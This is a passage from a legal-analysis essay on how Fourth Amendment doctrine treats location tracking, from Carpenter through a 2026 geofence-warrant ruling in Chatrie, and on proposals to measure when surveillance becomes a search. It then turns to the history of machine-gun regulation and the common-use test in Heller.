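In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court nevertheless found a search, by five votes to four. Roberts gave two reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine. A record of everywhere a person has been is far more revealing than a list of phone numbers, and people do not really share it, since they can hardly live without a phone and the phone produces the records automatically. He also stressed that the records are retrospective. Agents have to choose a suspect before they can attach a GPS device,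 but carriers kept tower records for up to five years, so the police could retrace the movements of someone they had not suspected at the time.

Roberts called the decision narrow. It left *Smith* and *Miller* standing and did not cover "tower dumps", in which a carrier lists every phone that used a tower at a given time. In a footnote he wrote that it was enough to hold that obtaining seven days of records is a search, and he did not decide whether obtaining fewer days would be one too. The number came from an order to a second carrier for seven days of records, of which the carrier produced only two. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, called the result an arbitrary six-day cutoff. That was a little unfair, because the footnote did not exempt shorter requests. Lower courts and police had to work without an answer on those requests for eight years.

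### Two hours near a credit union

On May 20, 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Video showed that he had apparently been talking on a phone beforehand. With no suspect, the police applied for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones inside a virtual boundary around a crime scene. The boundary they requested was a circle with a radius of 150 meters, which included a church.

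The data came from Location History, a Google service that more than 500 million people had switched on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Google first supplied anonymous records for the 19 phones inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine, and Google sent two hours of movements for those phones, both inside and outside the circle. Then the police chose three and asked for names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery.

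Google's Location History was much more precise than the records in *Carpenter*, which placed a phone within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Location History could place a phone within a circle with a 20-meter radius, an area roughly 250 to 8,000 times smaller. It also took about 720 readings a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

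On June 29, 2026, six justices agreed in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had carried out a search. Justice Kagan wrote for herself, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons. Kagan thought that every reason given in *Carpenter* applied to Google's records at least as well as to tower records. She added that Google's users treat Location History as their own. They look up a restaurant they liked or the route of a walk, and they can edit the entries, while hardly anyone asks a phone carrier for tower records.

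### Why the majority would not count hours

At about one reading every two minutes, two hours of tracking produces around 60 location points, compared with nearly 13,000 in *Carpenter*. The government argued that this was too little to count as a search. It relied on *Knotts*, in which officers had also followed someone for a matter of hours, and said that a brief record cannot show the repeated patterns that reveal the details of a person's life.

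Kagan rejected the idea that only patterns of movement are private. A person may want to keep even a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defense lawyer secret. Because a geofence starts from a place, police could also use one to list everyone who attended a political rally or a gun show, and two hours of data would be enough.

Then she rejected any threshold. "Where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies," she wrote, however much or little information the government obtains. In the 1967 phone-booth case, the FBI had recorded only 18 minutes of talk, and nobody thought that too short to count. An allowance measured in hours would also be hard to administer. If the limit were six hours, an officer might request the records for 6 a.m. to noon and then make a new request starting at 12:30. State and federal investigators working on the same crime might each claim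 an allowance. Kerr had raised similar questions about mosaics in 2012. His *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government but advised the justices not to rely on how short the period was.

Taken alone, the line that the Fourth Amendment applies where it applies is circular, since the dispute was over whether it applied. The test depends on what privacy people reasonably expect, and how long the surveillance lasts may well affect that. Alito had based his opinion in *Jones* on this point, and Kagan had joined it.

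Kagan's argument about the database is better. An officer who tails a car for two hours has to pick the car in advance and learns only where it went in that time. An officer with access to Google's records can wait until a crime has happened, then choose the two hours that matter from everything Google has stored, for anyone who had the service on. Kagan therefore thought the short window was more a convenience for the police than a limit on them. Her argument is also the best available answer to Gorsuch, who asked why an hour or two of digital tracking invades privacy when an officer following the same man for the same time does not.

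*Karo* was also a problem for the government because a phone goes indoors with its owner. The government conceded at oral argument that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search. It pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. But police can't know beforehand where the records will place someone, and the Court has long held that what a search turns up does not determine whether it was lawful.

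### Why it would not count users

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location. A phone generates tower records just by being on, but a user has to switch on Location History, and only about a third of Google account holders had done so. The government said this proved that people don't need Location History, so the third-party doctrine would apply after all.

Kagan first questioned how free the choice was. Google prompted people to enable the service when they opened an account, set up an Android phone or installed certain apps, and it warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt left out how often and how precisely the service would record their position. She also thought the one-third figure was too low, because the total apparently included account holders in countries such as China, where collecting Location History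 is illegal.

Kagan's larger objection was to making a constitutional right depend on a percentage. The government's lawyer had said that if 80 percent of active account holders had enabled the service, the case would be "much closer". Kagan asked what would happen if a popular feature became less popular, or if nearly everyone in one age group used it and hardly anyone else did. Neither users nor police could tell in advance which services were used widely enough for the right to apply. Almost everything on a smartphone requires a similar choice, including sending an email or saving a photo to the cloud, so the government's argument would have covered those as well.

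Under *Kyllo*'s "general public use" condition for thermal imagers, people may lose protection as a device spreads, whereas the government's theory in *Chatrie* would have given them more protection as a service spread, because using it would have come to look less like a choice. The majority refused to count users of Location History, but its reasoning still depends on phones being indispensable. Kagan noted that 91 percent of Americans now own a smartphone, up from 56 percent in 2013. Once a device has become that common, the majority won't examine its features one by one.

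### Property instead of privacy

Gorsuch would drop the privacy test. He finds no basis for it in the text of the Fourth Amendment and thinks judges apply it by instinct. He wrote that it isn't clear whether judges should determine what privacy people actually expect or what they ought to expect, and that courts are badly placed to do either. He also questions the third-party doctrine, doubting that most Americans expect no privacy in records held by their bank, doctor or pharmacist.

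Gorsuch would start with the Fourth Amendment's words "papers, and effects". In 1791 "effects" meant personal property of almost any kind. Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete his Location History, and Google's terms called it "your" information and promised to guard it against unauthorized access. Virginia law treats computer data as property and punishes people who copy it without permission. Gorsuch concluded that the records were Chatrie's effects and remained his while Google held them, like a diary left with somebody for safekeeping. On this view, the police searched Chatrie's property when they made Google look through the records, no matter how many hours of data were involved.

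Gorsuch's approach has no threshold either, and it would protect a bank customer or an email user to whatever extent contracts and state law make the records theirs. Its reliance on contracts is also a weakness, because companies like Google, which wrote the terms Gorsuch relied on, could reduce their users' constitutional protection by changing their terms.

### The dissents

Alito thought the Court should not have taken the case, and Justice Clarence Thomas joined this part of his opinion. Under the good-faith exception, courts admit evidence that officers found while reasonably relying on a warrant, even if the warrant later proves defective. A majority of the appeals court judges had already applied the exception to Chatrie, and the justices had declined to review that question, so Alito saw the ruling as advice that would not change the outcome. The ruling also concerned an obsolete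 technique, since in July 2025 Google had moved Location History onto users' devices and said it could no longer answer such warrants. Alito accused the majority of "striking a pose as a great champion of privacy".

On the merits, Alito first argued that courts did not regard an order to produce documents as a search until late in the nineteenth century. If a travel agency had contracted with Chatrie to log his road trips, Alito reasoned, a grand jury could have demanded the log and Chatrie would have had no ground to object. Alito also disputed the property theory, arguing that the police received a spreadsheet of facts about where phones had been and that nobody owns a fact about the past. Even if Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, he argued, the police could have asked its proofreader whether Chatrie was at the credit union.

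Alito then argued that *Carpenter*, even if it was good law, did not apply to this case. He reasoned that two hours is not the whole of a person's movements, that the circle centered on a bank, which is a public place, and that Location History is optional, unlike tower records. If the police happened to learn something about Chatrie inside a private place, he added, a court could exclude that part and keep the rest, as the Court had done in *Karo*. Kagan answered that the data from the second step showed some people going to private homes, a school and a hospital. Alito replied that Chatrie could not assert those people's privacy.

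He accepted that limits based on duration raise hard questions, but blamed *Carpenter* for them and thought the majority had only moved the difficulty elsewhere. Police still need no warrant for bank records, even though card payments can show which church a person gives to and which clinic he visits, and living without a card is not easy. He asked whether police now need a warrant for a list of Amazon purchases, a log of Venmo payments or a Google search history, and the majority did not say. This is the most serious gap in Kagan's opinion, because her reasons (that the records are revealing and that people don't truly share them) fit several of his examples about as well as they fit location records.

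Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined only the parts of Alito's opinion about the third-party doctrine and *Carpenter*'s limits. In one paragraph of her own, she wrote that she did not object to *Carpenter* or to taking the case, but thought Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed to Google. Her position leaves the 2018 ruling intact and makes the opt-in decisive. The Court would probably have reached the same position with two more votes.

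### The warrant on remand

A search can still be lawful, and the police in Virginia had a warrant. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had split evenly, to decide whether the warrant was sufficient at each of the three steps. In October 2026 the Fourth Circuit set the case for argument after a new round of briefs, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors urged it to find the warrant too broad, as Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reported. By early December the argument had shifted from the search to the warrant, which Reason's *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026) discusses.

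Chatrie's broadest claim is that no geofence warrant can be valid. Google had to search every account in the database to find 19 phones, which he compared to opening every safe-deposit box in a bank because one might hold contraband. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that the same logic would rule out tower dumps and warrants asking Google who searched for a particular poison before a murder. The Fifth Circuit (2024), which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had already held geofence warrants of this type unconstitutional, but it admitted the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. Kerr's brief argued instead that a narrow enough warrant is valid. He thought this warrant was probably valid at the first step and found the second step unclear.

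The later steps look more vulnerable. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt" to narrow the list and gave no criteria. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held those steps unconstitutional at once. She noted that the officers had first asked for additional data on all 19 phones and cut the number only because Google insisted, so a private company had been doing the magistrate's job.

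Scale still matters when judges decide whether a warrant is specific enough, because they look at how large an area and how long a period it covers. Requests for two hours and two years of data are now both searches, but a magistrate can approve one and refuse the other. The majority removed scale from the yes-or-no test of what counts as a search and left it to officials who can decide how much to allow.

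The ruling probably won't help Chatrie himself. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) expects the good-faith exception to keep the evidence admissible, which may include a gun, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller, and a confession. Carpenter lost on the same ground after winning in the Supreme Court. The ruling matters more for later investigations, because many other apps still store locations on company servers. UNC's example is Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep a customer's location.

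### A slide or a break

The three tracking cases that defendants won involved 28 days, seven days and two hours of tracking. Investigators chose these periods, so the decline doesn't show judges setting progressively lower limits. The table gives a more useful comparison by showing how the Court's decisions would have treated the same request, a warrantless demand to a company for one suspect's location records, at different dates.

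| Records requested | After *Smith* and *Knotts* (1983) | After *Jones* (2012) | After *Carpenter* (2018) | After *Chatrie* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | No search | No search | Undecided | Search |
| Seven days | No search | In doubt | Search | Search |
| 28 days | No search | In doubt | Search | Search |

The first two columns involve some inference, since the Court had not yet ruled on phone-location records and the doubt in 2012 comes from concurring opinions about GPS. Even so, the break is fairly easy to find. *Jones* signaled the change but did not make it. *Carpenter* then reversed the answer for a week or more of records and made the third-party doctrine uncertain for shorter periods, and *Chatrie* resolved that uncertainty. This was one break, with a long warning before it and a consolidation after it, so it doesn't fit the idea of steady adjustment well.

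Observers disagree about how much *Chatrie* changed the law. Just Security calls the decision "narrow and incremental", while Alito predicted an upheaval. Kerr, in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, called it surprising and expansive, and thought that people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home. Measured by the number of hours newly protected, the decision was incremental, because *Carpenter* had already covered the longer periods. The type of rule changed more, because *Carpenter* left room for a limit based on quantity and *Chatrie* removed it for phone-location records.

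The technology's capability had very little direct effect on where the legal lines fell. Google's records were hundreds or thousands of times more precise than tower records, and Kagan emphasized this, but under her rule the old tower records would have been enough to trigger protection. She asked what kind of record the police had obtained, much as Roberts in *Riley* had asked what kind of object they had searched.

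Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a law firm's note, suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. For phone locations it probably does, because if obtaining a single piece of location data is a search, courts don't need to consider the total. A network of license-plate cameras, however, can log a car's movements around a city for a month without using phone records. *Knotts* still allows the police to observe each of those journeys, so a driver who objects has to argue that together they amount to a search, and a judge has to decide how much tracking is too much.

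## Attempts to measure when surveillance becomes a search

In *Jones*, Justice Alito reasoned that tracking a car for four weeks used to cost too much, so nobody expected police to do it. He did not say how much it had cost, how much cheaper GPS had made it, or how large a saving should matter. The law professor Stephen Henderson called this "an empirical opinion without any empirics". In 2014 Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani tried to supply numbers from the cost of police work, while the computer scientist Steven Bellovin and three colleagues tried to derive them from location data.

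### The price of following a car

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) builds on an idea developed by the law professor Harry Surden, that the expense of surveillance protects people much as a legal right does. When technology removes that protection by making surveillance cheap, a court can replace it with a legal one, such as a warrant requirement. The title refers to Justice Alito's joke that a constable of the 1790s could have matched a GPS tracker only if he were tiny enough to hide in a coach for weeks.

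Bankston and Soltani estimated what it would cost federal agents to follow a car secretly around the clock, counting labor, running costs and fees but not equipment. An FBI agent cost about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits for about 2,600 hours of work, or $50 an hour. Because a target can easily spot or lose a single follower, they assumed a "surveillance box" of five agents, positioned so that one can follow whichever way the target turns. Five agents in five cars cost $275 an hour. A beeper reduces the crew to two agents in one car, at $105 an hour plus four agent-hours to attach and remove the device. A Stingray, which imitates a cell tower to detect nearby phones, also takes two agents and a car. A GPS tracker takes the same four agent-hours as a beeper and a service fee of about $40 a month, but nobody has to follow the car. For tracking through a phone company, they used the fees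 that carriers charged the police in 2009.

| Method | One day | 28 days | Per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $6,600 | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| Beeper and one car | $2,720 | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| Stingray and one car | $2,520 | $70,560 | $105.00 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone, through T-Mobile | $100 | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| Phone, through AT&T | $125 | $800 | $1.19 |
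| Phone, through Sprint | $30 | $30 | $0.04 |

The GPS total is $240, which covers four agent-hours at $50 each and a $40 service fee. Spread over the 672 hours in 28 days, that is 36 cents an hour. Five cars cost $184,800 over the same period, or 770 times as much. A beeper costs about 60 percent less than the five cars but nearly 300 times as much as GPS.

From these ratios Bankston and Soltani drew a rule of thumb that a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it. This fits the Supreme Court's results, since the beeper in *Knotts* cut costs by less than a factor of ten and the tracker in *Jones* cut them by far more. The rule also measures the jump in capability itself, which no court has done. It still sets a single threshold, so a method that cut costs by a factor of nine would get no extra scrutiny.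 Bankston and Soltani admitted that the factor of ten was "somewhat arbitrary" and offered it as one yardstick among others.

The best argument in "Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" concerns the number of people the police can follow. After *Jones*, the FBI said it had to get warrants for about 3,000 GPS trackers or switch them off. Following 3,000 people with five agents each would take 15,000 agents on duty at once. The FBI employed only 13,785 agents, too few even if all of them worked around the clock.

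### A time limit inside the cost rule

The result of the tenfold rule depends on how long the police watch, because a GPS tracker costs $240 whether it runs for an hour or a month, while the cost of a crew grows by the hour. For two hours, a beeper and its crew cost $410, less than twice the price of GPS. The beeper reaches ten times the price of GPS only after about 21 hours, and the five cars after about nine. Bankston and Soltani's figures don't show this effect of duration because their shortest comparison was a full day, by which time both methods have passed the tenfold mark.

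Cheaper trackers would not shift the limit much. Even if the monthly service were free, GPS tracking would still cost $200 in labor, so the rule would take effect after 17 hours instead of 21.

The rule gives an odder result for phones. Two hours of tracking would have cost the police $125 through AT&T, $100 through T-Mobile and $30 through Sprint, assuming that the carriers billed by the day or month. Compared with the $410 cost of using a beeper, only Sprint's price was low enough for the tracking to violate the customer's privacy under the rule. Bankston and Soltani would presumably reject this result, since they thought that phone tracking needed protection for any length of time. To avoid it, a court would have to apply the rule to a technology as a whole rather than to each use.

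The choice of baseline is a bigger problem for the tenfold rule. "Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" compares GPS with beepers, the generation just before it, and treats phone tracking as part of the GPS generation. If police adopted three new devices in turn, each costing a fifth as much as the last, no single step would reach the tenfold threshold, yet the third device would cost 1/125 as much as the original method. The rule could therefore miss a large drop in cost because it happened gradually.

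*Chatrie* makes the cost calculation unnecessary for phone-location records. The five-justice majority mentioned that the police could get these records with almost no effort, but its rule applies whatever a request costs. When the police ask about past movements, there is also no older cost to compare, because no surveillance crew could go back and watch. Alito complained in dissent that the only question now is whether a technique uses technology that an earlier age lacked to make location information easy to get, which is close to Bankston and Soltani's theory without the numerical threshold. He also listed nine features that the Court has considered in judging new technologies, including "costliness," prevalence and precision. Cost has therefore been one consideration among several in Fourth Amendment law for some time.

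### What a week of movements reveals

In *When Enough Is Enough* (2014), Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues measured surveillance by what the police learn instead of what they spend. They were responding to Kerr's complaint that nobody could say when separate observations become a mosaic. Their answer uses machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in one set of data and uses them to guess facts about another. They argue that a mosaic exists once the data can be used to guess, above some level of accuracy, things the police did not observe.

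They relied on other researchers' studies and ran no experiment of their own. Chaoming Song and colleagues had analyzed the phone records of 45,000 people and estimated that movement is potentially 93 percent predictable, with little variation from person to person. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues had found that four rough location points were enough to single out 95 percent of people. In an early GPS study, Jean Wolf and colleagues had used three days of data to classify trips as going home, going to work or something else, with about 93 percent accuracy.

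None of these results shows how accuracy grows as tracking continues. For that, Bellovin's team used *Incremental Learning with Accuracy Prediction of Social and Individual Properties* by Altshuler, Aharony and Pentland (2011), who had trained programs at MIT on mobile phone data to guess a person's ethnicity, life partner and student status, among other things. Accuracy jumped at certain points for some traits but not for others. Guesses about ethnicity hardly improved for about five weeks, then improved sharply, and did so again after about 27 weeks. Guesses about whether someone was born in America climbed at around 20 days, and guesses about a person's partner after five days.

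This is good evidence for the central claim of the mosaic theory, that more data can reveal disproportionately more. It gives little support for any particular limit, because the jumps come at different times for different questions. The phones in the MIT research also recorded more than location, so a GPS tracker on a car might produce quite different curves.

Bellovin's team proposed a way to find the limit mathematically. An analyst would plot accuracy against hours of tracking, fit a curve and look for the point where the slope is increasing sharply. Their example, an invented curve, puts the mosaic at about 108 hours. The second derivative, which measures how fast the slope is changing, rises by 0.17 units between 84 and 96 hours, by 0.19 in the next 12 hours and by 0.17 in the 12 after that. It therefore rises only slightly faster just before the supposed threshold than in the periods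 on either side. An officer who stopped at 100 hours would have learned almost as much as one who stopped at 110, but only the second would have needed a warrant.

They also suggested how accurate a guess must be before it invades privacy. If a program gives a 40 percent chance that a suspect stopped in San Francisco to pick up drugs, they divide 1 by 0.4 and round the result, 2.5, down to 2. They treat this as the number of plausible answers left, so the fact is still partly hidden. Above 50 percent only one answer is left, and by their test the police have intruded if the fact is private. The test works badly for yes-or-no questions. In a town where 80 percent of adults are married, anyone who guesses that a stranger is married will be right 80 percent of the time without any tracking.

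They based their proposed limit of about one week on the weekly rhythm of ordinary life, not on the accuracy curves. Adam Sadilek and John Krumm had found that a person's location today is a good predictor of where they will be in exactly seven days. In a blog post, *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), Bellovin called the one-week limit "tentative" and said it needed better experiments. The article treats a week as an upper bound for the average case, to be reviewed every few years because better algorithms will need less data. It also cites Slobogin's proposal of 48 hours, which he took from the time police may hold an arrested person before a judge must review the case. He conceded that this figure had nothing to do with how intrusive the tracking was.

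The seven days in *Carpenter* match the team's figure only by coincidence. The team's proposal lost more in *Chatrie* than any other proposal to measure surveillance, because it depends entirely on the quantity of data. Some of the team's evidence also favors the majority, since a week seems generous if four points can single out most people. A limit that shrinks as algorithms improve would have caused another problem, because police conduct that was lawful one year could become a search the next, although neither the conduct nor the Constitution had changed.

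### Cheap policing as a gain

In *Carpenter* the Court called phone tracking "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient" and treated this as a reason for concern. Ric Simmons, a law professor, argued in *Smart Surveillance* (2019) that this reasoning "turns the cost-benefit analysis on its head" because it discourages some of the most productive searches the police can make. Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, describes the book as a counterweight to a literature that mostly predicts disaster.

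Simmons proposes that courts compare how much a surveillance technique improves public safety with how much privacy it takes away, using numbers where possible. Arrest rates could measure the benefit, and surveys of how intrusive people find the technique could measure the loss of privacy. He leaves out what the police spend, since they already bear that expense. On this view, an hour of GPS tracking takes no more privacy from a suspect than an hour of being followed by five cars, and the money saved is a gain.

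The required justification would then rise with the intrusion. Tracking someone's public travels might require much less than probable cause. Continuous interception of calls might require probable cause, advance review and proof that no less intrusive method would work. This is much closer to a sliding scale than the Supreme Court's approach, which usually requires a warrant for small and large intrusions alike.

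The price of following a suspect affects how many people the police follow. At $184,800 for four weeks, only an important suspect is worth the expense, while at $240 almost anyone might be. Simmons is right that the price never measured the harm to the person followed. That harm stays the same when the price falls, but the total harm grows because the police follow more people. A cost-benefit calculation could include that total, but only if the surveys asked people about a city in which police use the technique on everybody.

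If the problem is the number of people affected, the most direct remedy is to limit that number. Henderson, who had complained that Alito gave no figures, later co-wrote *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson 2023), which proposes capping how many searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period. A budget would restore some of the scarcity that technology removed, without requiring a judge to decide on which day a lawful investigation becomes a search. But it would not restrain surveillance that courts do not count as a search unless the cap covered that too.

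The decision in *Chatrie* went against Simmons's position on phone location data. The majority noted that nobody is sure how often geofence warrants solve crimes, but it didn't need to know that to decide the case, as Simmons would have. Simmons also defends the third-party doctrine on the ground that millions of people knowingly share their data with companies, but the majority refused to apply it.

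### How lower courts managed without a number

Between *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, judges had no formula for deciding when other kinds of surveillance counted as searches. In *The Aftermath of Carpenter* (2022), the law professor Matthew Tokson examined all 857 federal and state judgments that cited *Carpenter* through March 2021. Courts seemed to care most about how revealing the data were, how much the police had collected, and whether people had disclosed the data automatically. Judges weighed the amount of data with the other factors and did not have to name a figure.

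The outcome of *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) depended on the kind of record involved. Police investigating a rape had used a warrant to ask Google who had searched for the victim's name or address shortly before the attack. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. William Fallon, a lawyer at the firm Robinson+Cole, cites the ruling as evidence that some courts still apply the third-party doctrine aggressively. The ruling now looks vulnerable because Kagan wrote in *Chatrie* that people do not share private information with a company, in the relevant sense, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", and searching Google is among the most ordinary of those things. Prosecutors can answer that the *Chatrie* holding covers only location records.

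In 2020, a contractor's planes photographed most of Baltimore for the city's police about once a second during daylight. A person appeared as little more than a dot, and the contractor kept the images for 45 days so that analysts could trace the dots to and from crime scenes. The city argued that analysts could follow anyone only in short stretches, since the planes did not fly at night. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a closely divided Fourth Circuit held that using the data was a search. The court reasoned that the police could use other information to connect the stretches, and that a record of everyone's outdoor movements for weeks goes far beyond what officers could do by tailing people.

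This fits *Chatrie* well, since there too the police could look back after a crime. It also shows that a duration limit would not have covered the weeks of camera recording, without which an analyst could not trace one dot for what might be only 20 minutes.

Judges have disagreed most about cameras on utility poles, which record only one house. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, found no search when agents used such cameras to watch the outside of an Illinois home for about 18 months. It reasoned that the cameras were an ordinary technology in public use and showed only what passers-by could see, though the judges were uneasy about where this might lead. In *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), the six judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, split three to three on whether agents had conducted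 a search by recording a Massachusetts home for eight months, but all six agreed that prosecutors could use the evidence.

The scholars' proposals would produce clearer answers than the judges did, though not the same ones. At Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour, having one agent at a time watch the Illinois house for 18 months would have cost more than $650,000. A camera would cost less than a tenth of that unless running it cost more than $65,000. Under their tenfold rule, the surveillance in both cases would be a search. Bellovin's one-week threshold is harder to apply, because the studies behind it tracked people from place to place, while a camera on a pole records only who comes and goes. Simmons would probably ask what the cameras contributed to the case and how intrusive the neighbors thought they were.

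*Chatrie* does not settle the question, since a phone goes indoors with its owner, while these cameras showed only the outside of a home. Either side could use its argument against thresholds. In *Tuggle* the difficulty of saying how many months would be too many counted in favor of letting the police record for as long as they liked, but the same difficulty with hours led the *Chatrie* majority to require a warrant from the first minute.

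## Machine guns and bump stocks

In the surveillance cases, citizens want protection from the better tools the police have, whereas in gun cases they want to own better tools that the government wants to keep from them. Judges have therefore had to decide whether the Second Amendment, ratified in the age of the musket, also covers the more capable weapons developed since.

### From three rounds a minute to nine hundred

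A trained soldier in 1791 could fire a musket about three times a minute because he had to load powder and ball through the muzzle for every shot. A semiautomatic gun loads the next cartridge itself but fires only one shot for each pull of the trigger. An automatic gun, or machine gun, keeps firing while the shooter holds the trigger down. In her dissent in the Supreme Court case *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), Justice Sotomayor collected firing rates for the AR-15, a popular semiautomatic rifle; the M16, its military counterpart; and an AR-15 with a bump stock, an accessory that helps the shooter work the trigger faster. The last column is calculated from these rates and ignores the time needed to change magazines.

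| Weapon | Rounds per minute | Time to fire 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Musket | about 3 | 10 minutes |
| AR-15, ordinary shooter | about 60 | 30 seconds |
| AR-15, professional sport shooter | up to 180 | 10 seconds |
| AR-15 with a bump stock | 400 to 800 | 2 to 5 seconds |
| M16 on automatic | 700 to 950 | 2 to 3 seconds |

An ordinary AR-15 shooter fires about 20 times as fast as a musketeer, and an M16 fires 12 to 16 times as fast as an ordinary AR-15 shooter. When Congress first regulated machine guns, it restricted the second increase in firing rate but not the first.

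Some judges doubt that rapid fire was new. Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit has pointed out that inventors were making guns that fired several shots without reloading by about 1500, that Meriwether Lewis carried a repeating air rifle across the continent, and that no American colony banned such weapons. This history shows that people in 1791 could imagine a gun that did not need reloading after every shot. It is weaker evidence of how they would have treated a gun that fires more than ten times a second with one pull of the trigger, because nobody then had to decide whether to ban one.

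### The laws of 1934 and 1986

Machine guns began as army weapons in the nineteenth century, and portable ones went on sale in the 1920s. Their makers marketed them to police departments, but gangsters got them too. Gunmen killed seven people in the St. Valentine's Day Massacre in Chicago, and four officers and their prisoner in Kansas City. According to the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Morgan* (2025), at least half the states began prohibiting machine guns soon after they reached the public. That federal appeals court ruling now governs the Kansas case discussed below.

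Congress followed with the National Firearms Act of 1934, which required owners to register machine guns and imposed a $200 tax on each transfer, but did not ban the guns. Congress meant the tax to be high enough to end the trade. The Senate committee thought a citizen might reasonably keep a pistol, but saw "no reason why anyone except a law officer should have a machine gun". Congress never raised the tax for inflation, so its real value has fallen by more than 90%.

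The Act also covered short-barreled shotguns, which led to the first Supreme Court case, *United States v. Miller* (1939). Two men had carried an unregistered one across a state line. The Court upheld the law because nobody had shown that such a gun had any reasonable relationship to a militia. It described the old militia as ordinary men who brought their own weapons, of a kind "in common use at the time". The defendants had no lawyer before the Court, which may be one reason the opinion is short and hard to interpret. Read literally, it seems to protect the weapons most useful to soldiers, which by 1939 included machine guns.

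In 1986 Congress went further and made it a federal crime for a private person to possess a machine gun unless someone lawfully owned that gun before the law took effect. Owners can still transfer these older registered guns, but their number cannot grow. The House committee cited criminals' increasing use of machine guns. The guns themselves had not changed much. A Browning automatic rifle from 1918 could fire at a rate of 480 rounds a minute, and an M16 fires at most about twice as fast. The law went from free sale to a ban while the weapon's rate of fire rose by much less than a factor of ten.

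Estimates of the number of machine guns left in private hands vary. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which keeps the register, counted 175,977 in 2016. In June 2025 it put the number that private people could lawfully buy and sell at about 234,718, or roughly one for every 1,450 Americans. That figure may be too high because it includes guns that no longer work and some that government agencies hold. The whole register contains about 2.4 million machine guns, most of which belong to police forces, other agencies and the dealers who supply them.

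### Heller and the soldier's rifle

The Court said little more about the Second Amendment until *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), in which a resident of Washington challenged the city's ban on handguns. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, held that the Amendment protects an individual's right to keep and bear arms for self-defense. He concluded that this right covers handguns because Americans choose them for protection more than any other weapon. One reason he gave for this preference was that a person can point a handgun at a burglar with one hand while dialing the police with the other.

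He then limited the right with two phrases that lower courts have argued over ever since. The right covers weapons "in common use" for lawful purposes, a phrase he took from *Miller*, but not "dangerous and unusual weapons", a phrase from old laws against carrying such weapons in public. Most courts treat the two phrases as a single test, so a weapon that law-abiding people commonly own for lawful purposes isn't dangerous and unusual, however deadly it is.

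Machine guns were the obvious difficulty, because if the Amendment existed so that citizens could serve in a militia, it ought to protect the rifle that soldiers carry. Scalia thought it would be "startling" if the 1934 restrictions on machine guns were unconstitutional, and he accepted that governments may ban "M-16 rifles and the like". He conceded that a modern militia might need weapons that are very unusual among private owners, and that the Amendment's opening words about a militia therefore fit the right less well than they once did. But he thought this could not change what the right meant.

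Under *Heller*, protection thus depends on how popular a weapon is among law-abiding people, and the weapon's power matters only indirectly. In 1791 a farmer and a soldier might carry much the same gun. The soldier's gun later improved enormously, but the constitutional right did not expand to match.

Kerr's theory of equilibrium-adjustment doesn't clearly settle whether this was a correction or a loss. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Equilibrium Adjustment and Second Amendment Doctrine* (2020) tried to apply the theory to guns and found several balances to preserve, whereas the Fourth Amendment has one. A judge could try to restore the old balance between citizens and the army, between citizens and the police, or between a householder and a burglar. Restoring the balance with the army would protect the M16, while restoring the balance with a burglar may require protecting no more than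 a handgun. *Heller* in effect chose the balance between householder and burglar by basing the right mainly on self-defense.

### The circularity objection

Justice Breyer, dissenting in *Heller*, argued that the common-use test is circular. Few people own machine guns partly because Congress restricted them in 1934, yet the Court treated their rarity as a reason Congress may restrict them. If legislatures lifted the restrictions and people bought machine guns to guard their homes, the majority's test would protect those guns. He added that the test encourages legislators to ban a very dangerous new weapon immediately, because they will lose the power to do so once it sells well.

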